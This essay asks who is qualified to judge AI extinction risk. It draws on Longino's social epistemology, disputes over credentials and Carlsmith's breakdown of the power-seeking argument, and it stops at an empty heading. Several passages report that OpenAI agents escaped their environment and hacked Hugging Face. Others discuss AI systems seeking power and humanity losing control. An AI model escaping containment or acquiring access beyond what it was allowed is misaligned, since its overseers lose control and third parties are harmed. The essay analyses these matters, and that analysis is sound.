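# Who counts as qualified to judge AI risk when no credential settles it

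## Why AI risk research has no agreed qualification

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. Some of the work is technical, including the best-known branch, alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The rest is in forecasting, ethics, security and public policy. Researchers include computer scientists at universities and AI companies, philosophers, staff of small non-profit institutes, and writers on internet forums, some of whom have no degree in a relevant subject.

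Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, called most scenarios of this kind preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). An editor or parliamentary committee looking for an expert cannot look up which of the two men qualifies, because no institution keeps a list of experts on AI risk.

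### What a credential does in medicine

A credential is a degree, post or licence that an institution issues as evidence of competence. Medicine has one of the most developed systems. In the United States, doctors must finish medical school, pass national examinations and complete at least a year of supervised hospital training to get a full licence from a state medical board. In Britain, the General Medical Council keeps a register of everyone who may practise. Teachers can examine medical students because medicine has a very large number of settled cases, such as biopsies already found to be malignant or benign, and candidates who keep getting them wrong fail.

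A patient who knows no physiology can check in a minute that a doctor is on the public register, then follow the doctor's advice without assessing the reasons for it. Philosophers call this deference. If a board finds a doctor dangerous or dishonest, it can withdraw the licence, which makes it illegal for the doctor to practise. Licensed doctors can still be wrong, and two cardiologists may disagree about the same patient, but nobody has to work out first whether they are cardiologists.

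Research science uses a looser version, with doctorates, university posts and peer review in place of a register. Even this seems to earn trust. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article about the field's separation from academia, attributes much of the public's confidence in scientists to peer review, credentialing and long training. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults expected scientists to act in the public interest. The survey measured that confidence, but the explanation for it is the reporter's.

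### Why nobody can issue one for AI risk

An examiner needs right answers, and the central question about AI risk has none yet, because no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction come from no validated model or method, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that policymakers see. An estimate of 10 per cent looks like an actuary's calculation but may be a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to predict the progress of AI. But if they are right about extinction, no examiner could mark a candidate's estimate as correct or mistaken, whether it was one in a thousand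 or one in three.

Others have doubted that AI risk research had any subject to be an expert in. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that proposing safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) and reply that AI systems already act in the world and that safety researchers have published a good deal about them.

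In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tools. Researchers now have real failures to study, and some people can explain them better than others. Concluding from the break-in that AI could cause a catastrophe still requires an inference, and commentators drew opposite conclusions. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal saw a small instance of what writers on AI risk had long predicted, a system that pursues its task without malice and without regard for the law. In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill saw an ordinary failure of containment.

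Cantrill's larger complaint is that AI risk crosses too many fields for one kind of expert. He argues that a catastrophe involves a long chain of causes and that understanding one link does not mean understanding the others, which is why American accident investigators send out teams of experts from many disciplines. His example of an expert who overlooked this is Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks and who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Hinton knew what image-recognition software could do but, on Cantrill's account, had never asked what radiologists do besides read images. The example is fair, but it supports Cantrill's argument less than he wants, because the behaviour of future AI systems is much closer to Hinton's own work than the work of a hospital department is.

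Cantrill offers a RAND report on extinction risk as a better model. For the report, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon consulted eleven colleagues: six in biotechnology, two in nuclear weapons, two in risk analysis and one in climate change. They deliberately consulted no AI experts, because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop, and asked only what an AI would have to be able to do to cause each disaster. This is a sensible approach, but it addresses only half the problem. Whether AI systems will acquire those capabilities, and whether they would use them in that way, are questions for the AI experts the team chose not to consult. No single university department could teach both halves or examine students in them.

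### How the field grew up outside universities

Much of the early work on AI risk took place outside universities, which might otherwise have created a qualification for it, as they did for public health, an equally interdisciplinary subject. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, set out to build AGI and then concluded that he might not be able to control it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which, as Shapira notes in *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many prominent researchers trace their decision to enter the field to Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction.

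Academics took up AI risk one at a time. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the "paperclip maximiser" in a 2003 paper, describing an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. His book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe".

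The discussion of AI risk took place mainly online, usually on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. People who worked on the mathematics of alignment had a smaller site from about 2015, the Agent Foundations Forum. Its successor, the AI Alignment Forum, opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders wanted to give leading researchers a place to exchange ideas and newcomers a way in. Writers become members by earning the trust of existing members, and a professional post in alignment is not enough. Part of the attraction of these forums was that publishing on them was fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else.

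Meanwhile the experiments became too expensive for universities. From the early 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, could offer safety researchers more computing power and more time than a professor could, along with a good deal of freedom. That freedom shrank from about 2022, when the companies began to turn their research into products. One former OpenAI employee described a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff went through papers and commented mostly on how they would look. Other researchers went to non-profits such as Apollo, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates frontier models. These groups live largely on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. One such donor, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main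 funder.)

A job at one of these companies or a grant from one of these foundations works as a credential of sorts, since somebody has judged the person competent. But the people doing the judging know each other, and an outsider who distrusts them has no other body to consult. METR, for example, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder came from OpenAI, and has hired from both the leading AI companies and organisations in the effective altruism network.

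### The claimants and their complaints

Machine learning researchers with doctorates claim authority because they know how the systems work. They regularly complain that forum writers don't know what others have already done. Researchers in natural language processing, for instance, say that enthusiasts for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, stay away from the established conferences and so keep rediscovering known methods. Krueger warned LessWrong's users in 2023 that some academics place them on the peak of "mount stupid", where confidence is highest and knowledge lowest. Machine learning researchers can also cite Littman's objection about airbags against philosophers.

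Academic philosophers claim authority over the concepts and arguments, such as what intelligence is, whether a machine could have goals, and whether a conclusion follows. They complain that engineers settle such questions without noticing. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* gives examples, including Russell's remark that people are also only predicting the next word when they speak. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who once worked at Google, objects to this habit of describing human beings as if they were machines. Like computer scientists, philosophers can also complain that much of what amateurs on the forums present as new already has a literature.

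Forum writers, some self-taught and some using lasting pseudonyms, say that they took the problem seriously when the professors would not, and that anyone can read their arguments. They accuse credentialed critics of not having done the reading. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a page about a 2022 exchange, a reader who loves Pinker's books regretted that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with core ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that a system with almost any goal will find power and resources useful. Another wondered whether anyone had written a good enough introduction for Pinker to find. Pinker has described the discussion of AI as an existential threat as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI", in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential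 risk* (2023) quotes with approval.

Both charges have some merit. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in machine learning venues, a common answer was that they did not know how to write machine learning papers.

The camps also share members. Alex Turner was one of LessWrong's top users by karma, a score based on other users' votes. He also has a doctorate in alignment from Oregon State University, did postdoctoral work at Russell's centre and was a researcher at Google DeepMind until he resigned, as Shapira relates in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. People can cite whichever of these facts helps them count or discount his opinion.

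### A book, a resignation and a challenge

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if any company builds AI smarter than humans at everything, all life on Earth will end. Both the book's promoters and its critics appealed to credentials. Its publisher, Penguin, introduced Yudkowsky and Soares as "pioneering researchers in the field". The book's website lists endorsers with their titles, including three from outside machine learning: a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a professor of physics and a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security.

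Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, weighed the two men's backgrounds differently. One on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own forum, found the story plausible but wondered whether it was true, and noted that the two are not machine learning researchers and do no experimental work in the field (*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider*). Another, on a forum for effective altruists, expected a clear explanation because Yudkowsky had spent twenty years on the subject, and was disappointed by the book (*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Shariatmadari (2025) wrote in the Guardian that the two do not represent the scientific consensus, but that a serial prophet of doom can still be right (*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*).

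Collier began *More Was Possible* by saying she was not the most qualified person to judge the book, because it was written for people who had not already read millions of words on AI safety, and she had. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, dismissed the question of qualifications and held that all that mattered was whether the claim was correct. That principle is hard to dispute, but it gives little help to a reader who cannot tell whether the claim is correct.

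The dispute resumed a year later, in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The writer in Prospect thought it strange that the resignation of a "junior researcher" should set off such a panic, and stranger that so few journalists asked why working on the technology should make someone an authority on its future. But Hinton, a senior figure in the field, had said on television that a colleague of Coxon's was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. The writer could not dismiss Hinton as junior, and turned instead to the industry's framing of the debate.

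Others looked at who Coxon associated with. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, a journalist admitted to lacking the qualifications to judge the danger, and said it gave them pause that so many of those who fear it belong to movements whose ideas seemed absurd. Singal, who discloses donating to effective altruist causes, calls this the weirdo argument. His main example is a New York Times column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport explained AI leaders' apocalyptic talk as the way people always talk in the rationalist movement, which formed around Yudkowsky. Newport has a point about testimony. If members of a group would sound the alarm whatever the evidence, a listener learns little from their alarm. But that doesn't make their arguments any weaker, and as Singal notes, the calmer voices Newport preferred include the chief executive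 of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

Alexander lost patience with Pinker and on 20 September challenged him to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had spread the view that people who fear AI cannot be trusted because they are male or live unconventionally. Pinker declined, denied attacking anyone personally and asked for an answer to his arguments. Alexander responded to them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, relying heavily on things Pinker had written since 2019 that he took as predictions that AI would not get much more intelligent. Neither man has a degree in machine learning. The credential Alexander brought up was Pinker's standing as one of America's leading public intellectuals, and he wanted to see Pinker try to reconcile that standing with what he had written.

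## The requirement that qualified participants share authority equally

Pinker's readers and Alexander's can each give a reason he should be heard, and no institution can decide between them. The philosopher of science Helen Longino asks how a research community must treat its critics before anyone should call its conclusions knowledge. Part of her answer is that qualified participants must share authority equally. She wrote about science in general, with many of her examples from biology, so her account needs some adapting before an editor or a forum moderator can use it.

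### Why evidence needs critics

Theories often make causal claims that do not follow logically from the correlations in the data. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, gives the example of a hormone correlated with a certain kind of behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. A colleague who thinks the hormone is a by-product of those processes can accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the data do not determine which theory to accept. In discussing the break-in at Hugging Face, Singal and Cantrill similarly agreed that the agents had escaped but disagreed about what such an escape is a sign of.

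Longino's contextual empiricism holds that observation and experiment are the best grounds for accepting a theory, but that the same data can support different theories, depending on researchers' background assumptions. Researchers rarely state these assumptions and often do not notice them, so personal preferences and social values can get into a theory without anyone intending it.

The study of dominance in primates is a good illustration. According to Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, a review of one of Longino's books, researchers before the 1970s concentrated on aggression between males. After women entered the field in significant numbers, some of them noticed that males of apparently low rank fathered offspring by making friends with females. Earlier researchers had missed this because they were watching the fights, not because anyone had suppressed it.

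The idea that knowledge depends on criticism long predates Longino. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that human minds are fallible and that only free discussion can assure people that even their true beliefs are justified. Karl Popper later limited the role of criticism to eliminating false theories. Longino adds that it matters who the critics are. If everyone in a community shares an assumption, its members can criticise each other for years without questioning it, and may even become surer of it because it seems to have survived so much scrutiny. She therefore wants communities to listen to outsiders too, and she treats every background assumption as provisional because a later critic may see what all the present ones miss.

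### Four conditions for useful criticism

Longino lists four features that a community needs for criticism to improve its theories. Rolin (2021) names them as they appear in Longino's book *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002): publicly recognised venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards and tempered equality of intellectual authority. Longino stated an earlier version more fully in a 1996 paper.

The venues are forums where people can publicly criticise evidence, methods and assumptions, such as journals and conferences. Longino wanted more than the existing ones. She thought a community should value criticism as highly as original research (Levisohn 2001, *Inclusion and Objectivity*).

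Uptake means that the community answers criticism and changes its views where the criticism succeeds. Miller and Pinto, in *Epistemic Equality*, describe a researcher who presents a paper at a conference, cannot answer serious objections from the audience, and then gives exactly the same paper to a different audience without mentioning them. Both conferences provided a forum for criticism, but the speaker did not take the criticism up. A community need not give in to every critic, however. Longino writes that it may keep an assumption it learns lacks firm support, unless the assumption conflicts with agreed data or with the community's other commitments. Its members must still admit that it is an assumption and be less confident in whatever they have built on it.

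Shared public standards let people tell which criticism is relevant. They include the aims of the research, rules of method and ethical guidelines. Members have to attend only to criticism that bears on these aims. Longino writes in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that anyone can use the standards to evaluate a community's work, including people who do not share all of them. People can also criticise the standards by holding some fixed for the moment and using them to question the others.

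Equality of intellectual authority requires a community to reach consensus through a critical dialogue in which all relevant perspectives are represented. If researchers agree because a funder or a government pressured them, or because they excluded dissenters, their agreement does not meet this requirement.

### What tempers the equality

In her 1996 paper, Longino explains that equality imposes "duties of inclusion" but does not require a community to grant each individual equal authority on every matter, regardless of past record or training. In *The Fate of Knowledge* she calls the equality "tempered". Ability and relevant expertise may affect whose views a community takes seriously, but social position and economic power may not.

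Miller and Pinto compare the requirement of equal authority to Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. On their reading, a rule for distributing something is fair only if it rests on a rational connection between the thing and the quality that entitles people to it. Expertise, unlike wealth, has that connection to influence over a scientific discussion. Their standard example of wealth gaining such influence is the tobacco industry, which paid for research that cast artificial doubt on the harms of smoking. They add that even a community that admits people strictly by expertise will lose potential contributors, perhaps without ever encountering them, if the poor cannot get the education or academic careers through which people acquire expertise.

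Miller and Pinto point out a tension in Longino's account. Longino says that a community should ignore people's social backgrounds when it allots authority. But she also describes the exclusion of women and members of certain racial minorities from science as "not only a social injustice but a cognitive failing" (quoted in Freedman 2009, *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*), and nobody can notice that failing without looking at backgrounds. Miller and Pinto think no definition of expertise can resolve the tension. It seems less serious if a community ignores backgrounds at one time and examines them at another. For example, a journal editor should ignore who wrote a manuscript while judging it, but should notice when reviewing the year's referees that nearly all of them trained in the same three departments.

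### Who decides who is qualified

Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* gives Longino's fourth condition as an equal distribution of intellectual authority among the "qualified". Kitcher complained that Longino had, by her own admission, only gestured towards a way of deciding who is qualified. He wrote that she understood that giving the uninformed a vote would be a disaster, but that it was not apparent how she proposed to prevent it.

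Miller and Pinto argue that using credentials to determine who is qualified fails exactly where people most need it to work. Suppose a new subject attracts physicists, statisticians and doctors, and each group claims to have the relevant training. To decide well whose credentials count, a committee must know which kinds of training help with the subject, so its members must already have some expertise in it. But somebody must have recognised their expertise when choosing them, and the same question arises about that person. Medicine escaped this infinite regress through its settled cases, but AI risk has not.

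Miller and Pinto also consider whether a community could drop credentials and give people influence in proportion to the evidence that they are credible. If this means the evidence people would have in ideal circumstances, the rule is correct but useless, because nobody is in those circumstances. If it means the evidence a responsible person can actually collect, the rule will reflect existing prejudices, since some of the evidence about overlooked people is hard to find and some does not exist. Miller and Pinto still think the rule is reasonable for an individual deciding whom to believe.

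Credentials have two further faults, in their view. They leave out people who know a subject from experience, such as the sheep farmers and beekeepers whose local knowledge scientists have dismissed. Credentialed experts can also misuse their authority, which even a flawless test of expertise would not prevent. In the 1950s leading biologists hid their disagreements about safe levels of radiation to protect their professional image. In a survey for *Nature*, 15.5 per cent of scientists admitted that they had changed the design, method or results of a study under pressure from a funder.

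Miller and Pinto therefore ask who is likely to be missing and propose bringing those people in, instead of trying to perfect the criterion. Credited experts keep their place, with little or no extra influence for prestige. People with uncredited expertise, members of relevant disempowered groups, and people with a stake in the outcome should join them as equals. Patients, for example, should help write the manual that psychiatrists use to classify mental disorders. Miller and Pinto do not want to include everybody with an opinion, and they repeat the historian Naomi Oreskes's warning against confusing real uncredited experts with celebrities, lobbyists and newspaper opinion writers.

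This proposal does not entirely escape the regress. Miller and Pinto ask only for "seemingly" relevant expertise and admit that this is approximate, but somebody still has to decide what seems relevant. Their proposal does make mistakes easier to correct. Members can hear and judge what a wrongly admitted person contributes, whereas they may never find out that they wrongly excluded someone. This is a good reason to lean towards inclusion when in doubt, as Miller and Pinto recommend for members of underrepresented groups, provided that the community has time to answer everyone it admits.

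### Cranks

A crank is someone who keeps pressing a claim that a field has good reason to reject and ignores the reasons. Levisohn's example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa publicly doubted the accepted cause of AIDS and drew attention to a few dissident researchers who denied that HIV was responsible. Most AIDS researchers wanted nothing to do with the dissidents. Levisohn argues that, on Longino's account, this exclusion makes the researchers' theory less objective, even though the people they excluded were wrong. Mbeki had backed down by the middle of 2000, and Levisohn suspects that he did so under pressure from international agencies and that the arguments had little to do with it. Levisohn would like to be able to say that scientists may impose their view in such a case because it is correct, or as correct as a scientific view can be.

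Longino's conditions favor the dissidents less than Levisohn suggests. They oblige AIDS researchers to answer an objection that bears on their evidence. But if the researchers have answered it and the dissidents repeat it unchanged, the dissidents are ignoring criticism. The researchers need not answer the objection again, and no health ministry has to divide its budget between the two theories. The 1996 paper also allows a community to consider a person's past record. Levisohn grants that Longino would share his concerns about Mbeki, and points to her criticism of creationism.

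Miller and Pinto are more welcoming. They give "a qualified yes" to letting creationists and opponents of vaccination take part in science. They say that hostility to science often results from exclusion, as with the AIDS activists who dropped their blanket rejection of clinical methods once they joined the American drug regulator's committees. Some opponents of vaccination have raised reasonable questions about safety that health officials misunderstood. Miller and Pinto would turn away people who reject science stubbornly, but only after scientists have tried to reconcile with them. They add that philosophers take some defenders of intelligent design seriously without causing philosophy to collapse, and that biology would not collapse either.

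The comparison with philosophy is weak because a bad argument wastes a philosophy seminar's time, but patients may die if a health ministry hesitates over one. Cranks can also be numerous and are sometimes well funded. Miller and Pinto note that many patient advocacy groups represent the interests of pharmaceutical companies. They think such groups should be excluded but concede that the problem has no easy solution.

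A moderator can settle some cases without deciding who is a crank. A critic is entitled to a first answer if the point bears on the community's standards, and to a second if he or she has taken account of the first. The moderator then only has to check how the critic responded to the last reply, which is usually in writing. This works only if someone has written a proper reply and left it where newcomers can find it. Communities that are tired of an objection tend to skip this step, and then they cannot tell a crank from a newcomer with the same question.

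### Objections to the account

Several philosophers accept that criticism is useful but doubt that Longino has shown why the critics should be diverse or equal. Freedman objects most directly, arguing that a diverse group of researchers can agree on something false, as scientific communities often have. Longino's procedure shows that a theory has met the group's standards, but Freedman sees no reason to think it shows anything about the world. Longino answers that reality limits what works, and gives the example that nobody ever cured hunger by consulting tea leaves. Freedman replies that this assumes what Longino needs to prove, that bad standards will reliably fail. She concludes that diversity is worth having for political reasons, because it exposes research to a wider range of human needs.

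Freedman is right that diversity guarantees nothing, but she agrees that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to include someone who spots an unwarranted assumption. An editor choosing critics cannot have a guarantee, so better odds are enough. Miller and Pinto add that if researchers accept a true theory only because nobody thought of a rival they would have preferred, they were lucky to accept it, and a more varied group is less likely to depend on that kind of luck. They also imagine a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study, all paid for by tobacco companies. Nobody will discover that this evidence is weaker than it looks until someone notices who is missing.

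Freedman's doubt about whether the world corrects false theories matters more for AI risk than for most sciences. A false theory about a hormone will sooner or later lead to a failed experiment, but a false theory that AI is safe might not fail until it is too late to correct, and people who wrongly predict catastrophe can always move the date. With less correction from events, a community has to rely more on its critics.

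Levisohn writes that people think a theory is correct because the world is a certain way, not because they admire the inclusiveness of those who hold it. But Longino distinguishes objectivity from truth, as Levisohn mentions in a note, and uses objectivity chiefly to describe how a community conducts its inquiries. On this view, inclusiveness is a reason for confidence in a result, as Levisohn allows it can be, but does not make the result true.

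He also objects that nobody can say in advance which assumptions are flawed or whose inclusion will expose them. He notes that Longino's principles would even require feminist researchers to include anti-feminists, a conclusion he finds strained. Longino would do better to accept it, since a feminist community can share an invisible assumption as easily as any other. In a passage Freedman quotes, the philosopher James Robert Brown treats not knowing in advance as a reason for variety. He argues that people cannot remove their biases one by one because they do not know what they are, so the next best thing is to have theorists with many different prejudices produce rival theories and then choose the best.

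Kitcher thinks Longino has run two problems together. Sometimes a community misses the right hypothesis because it has excluded the people likely to think of it, as in the study of primates. At other times its hypotheses are correct but serve only some people's interests, as when medical research neglects infectious diseases that kill huge numbers of people in poor countries. He says greater democracy helps with both, but the first problem calls for researchers with different points of view, and the second for changes to the institutions that fund research. Longino can accept this distinction without giving anything up. It also helps anyone putting together a panel, who needs to know whether each member is there to find errors or to speak for people the decision will affect.

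*A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* (Wray, 1999) defends Longino against charges by Kitcher and two other philosophers. It credits her with recognising that not all social factors have the same adverse effect, whereas an older complaint treated social influences on science as sources of error. For example, pressure from a funder and a good question at a seminar are both social influences, but they need not affect research in the same way.

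The hardest objection to answer is Sample's (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*. He argues that any theory of how science should work excludes some people from authority, and that the excluded are not always dishonest or incapable of reasoning. During the pandemic, people who favoured treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine resented the preference for randomised trials, which gave their anecdotes no standing. Sample thinks that Longino's own account rests on a form of political liberalism, and he asks what entitles a philosopher to set such ideals for everyone else. Longino does exclude people, as anyone who sets a standard must. But because she lets people criticise the standards as well as the theories, the advocates of hydroxychloroquine can still argue, though probably without success, that randomised trials are the wrong test.

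### The equality test

Longino's conditions, with Miller and Pinto's corrections, suggest four questions that an editor, moderator or reader can ask about any standard for deciding who is qualified.

1. Does the standard track ability to contribute, and not position, money or connections? This is what tempers the equality. A standard can depend partly on position without anyone intending it, so the person asking has to look at who actually meets it as well as at how it reads.
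2. Is there a public route by which an outsider can meet it? If people can qualify only by knowing someone who has already qualified, the regress goes on in private. A public route can be long and difficult, but outsiders must be able to find out what it is and have a realistic chance of completing it.
3. Do all who meet it get the same hearing and reply? Longino's conditions about forums and uptake come in here. A community may admit people by a fair rule and then answer only the famous ones.
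4. Can those who fail it still criticise, and can the standard itself be challenged? No standard for a young field will be right the first time, and the people it wrongly excludes are the ones most likely to know what is wrong with it.

A standard can do badly on one question and still be worth using for some purposes. Failing the fourth question is the most serious failure, because when outsiders cannot criticise, any others are likely to go unnoticed.

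Journal peer review, which every science uses, is a good test case for the questions. An author sends a manuscript to a journal, whose editor rejects it at once or sends it to a few researchers, called referees. The referees report on its faults and recommend whether to publish, and the editor decides. Readers outside the field often take publication as a sign that the author is qualified.

Publication tracks ability to a fair extent, because referees read the work itself, which no one does when checking a degree. But at many journals the referees can see the author's name and employer, so reputation may influence them. Some journals solve that problem by hiding the names, but this does nothing about the clinicians Miller and Pinto mention, who put their names to papers they did not write.

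Most journals accept submissions from anybody and publish instructions for preparing them, although an outsider without access to a laboratory or a university library will find some of those instructions hard to follow. Editors choose referees by inviting people whose work they know, and there is usually no way to apply. Peer review therefore has separate standards for publishing and for judging what others publish, and only the first has a public way to apply.

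Peer review does worst on equal hearing and reply. One author receives three pages of careful comments, while another, whose manuscript may be no worse, gets a two-line rejection from the editor. Authors must answer every point from the referees, who need not reply. After publication, critics depend on the editor's willingness to print their letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists repeat only some work to check it and take many results on trust, though readers tend to assume that others will repeat the work and catch any mistakes. By its account, Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism was not debunked until twelve years later.

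A rejected author can still try another journal, post the paper online or criticise the papers the journal preferred. Researchers also argue openly about how reliable peer review is, often in peer-reviewed journals, and editors have changed their rules in response, for example by hiding authors' names. Peer review therefore does well on the fourth question.

An editor using publications to judge whether a contributor is qualified could reasonably treat a refereed paper as some evidence that its author can meet a field's standards. Having no refereed papers is much weaker evidence of incompetence, since the contributor may never have submitted anything, or an editor may have rejected their work without giving reasons. To make better use of peer review, an editor could hide authors' names from referees, publish an open call for new referees, and give every rejected author at least one reason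 they could answer.

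## Deciding which claim and which power are at stake

People are qualified to judge particular claims for particular purposes. A refereed paper shows that its author can meet a field's standards on the paper's subject, but an editor may want an opinion on something else. Someone who deserves a careful reply on a forum may be a poor choice to run it. The question "Is she qualified on AI risk?" therefore can't be answered until the person asking says which claim she would judge and what power she would get if the answer were yes.

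### The claims inside the risk

The case for extinction risk is a chain of separate claims. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith divides one version of it into six claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith is a philosopher who worked at the time for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction.

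His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to represent how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six estimates gives about 5 per cent by 2070, though by May 2022 he had raised his figure to more than 10 per cent. The forecasting company Good Judgment later had the same claims assessed by superforecasters, people whose past predictions of world events have been unusually accurate. Carlsmith compared their estimates with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

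| Claim (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
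| Some deployed systems will seek power and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three claims and far less worried about the last three, which nobody could tell from the two totals. (Their 1 per cent is a direct estimate. Multiplying their separate figures would give about 0.2 per cent.)

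Machine learning researchers know what present systems can do, and organisations such as METR measure it. Predicting when a capability will arrive is a different skill, which depends as much on trends in computing power and spending as on how a model works. Carlsmith relied on colleagues' forecasting models, a public prediction site and a survey of AI experts whose answers varied with the wording. Forecasts also depend on definitions. One superforecaster gave different forecasts for two meanings of "strategic awareness", Carlsmith's name for the third property. The superforecasters as a group put the chance of the kind of system Carlsmith describes by 2070 at 80 per cent, but the chance of AGI by then at only 40 per cent. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ but leaves open whether that explains so large a gap.

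Economists, military planners and professional software buyers know more about incentives than most computer scientists do. Carlsmith gave several reasons why companies might not want planning systems. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to need one, and specialised tools are often better. AI companies have since made agents a main product, so buyers and investors now have evidence that nobody had in 2021. Machine learning researchers are still the better judges of one part of the question, which is whether the cheapest way to train a useful system tends to produce a planner even when nobody asked for one.

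The difficulty of alignment is the claim on which people who train models have the best evidence, because they see what training does. But their experience comes from existing models, and people disagree about whether it carries over to much more capable ones. Dividing this claim further helps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates out the claim that some systems will have "situational awareness", meaning that they will represent that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Experimenters can test existing models for this directly.

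Judging claims about power-seeking AI takes both mathematics and philosophy. Alex Turner and his colleagues proved theorems meant to show that agents with many different goals will tend to seek power. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. Checking a proof takes mathematical training, but deciding whether its definitions describe any AI system a company might build also takes other kinds of knowledge, and no single career supplies them all.

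Cybersecurity staff, epidemiologists, emergency planners and specialists like those RAND consulted can judge only part of the question of whether people could correct a power-seeking system in time. Carlsmith explains that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it. Pathogens and computer viruses come closer to doing so, but they cannot plan. Nobody has training in containing an opponent that is better at strategy than they are. The superforecasters' estimate for this claim was an eighth of Carlsmith's, and no credential could settle which is closer to the truth.

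The last claim is an ethical one, about whether a future that humans no longer control would be a catastrophe. Skill at predicting elections is little help in judging that, but philosophers can at least explain what the question involves. Carlsmith gives the claim's philosophical nature as another reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40 per cent.

Nobody has a credential for choosing the breakdown either. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith breaks down how catastrophe could happen rather than how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this may lower everyone's estimates, because each extra step gives people another chance to be hopeful. Carlsmith's version also leaves out dangers such as deliberate misuse of AI. An editor can use the six claims to match people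 to questions without accepting the arithmetic, and should let those people point out missing claims.

### Hearing, weight and control

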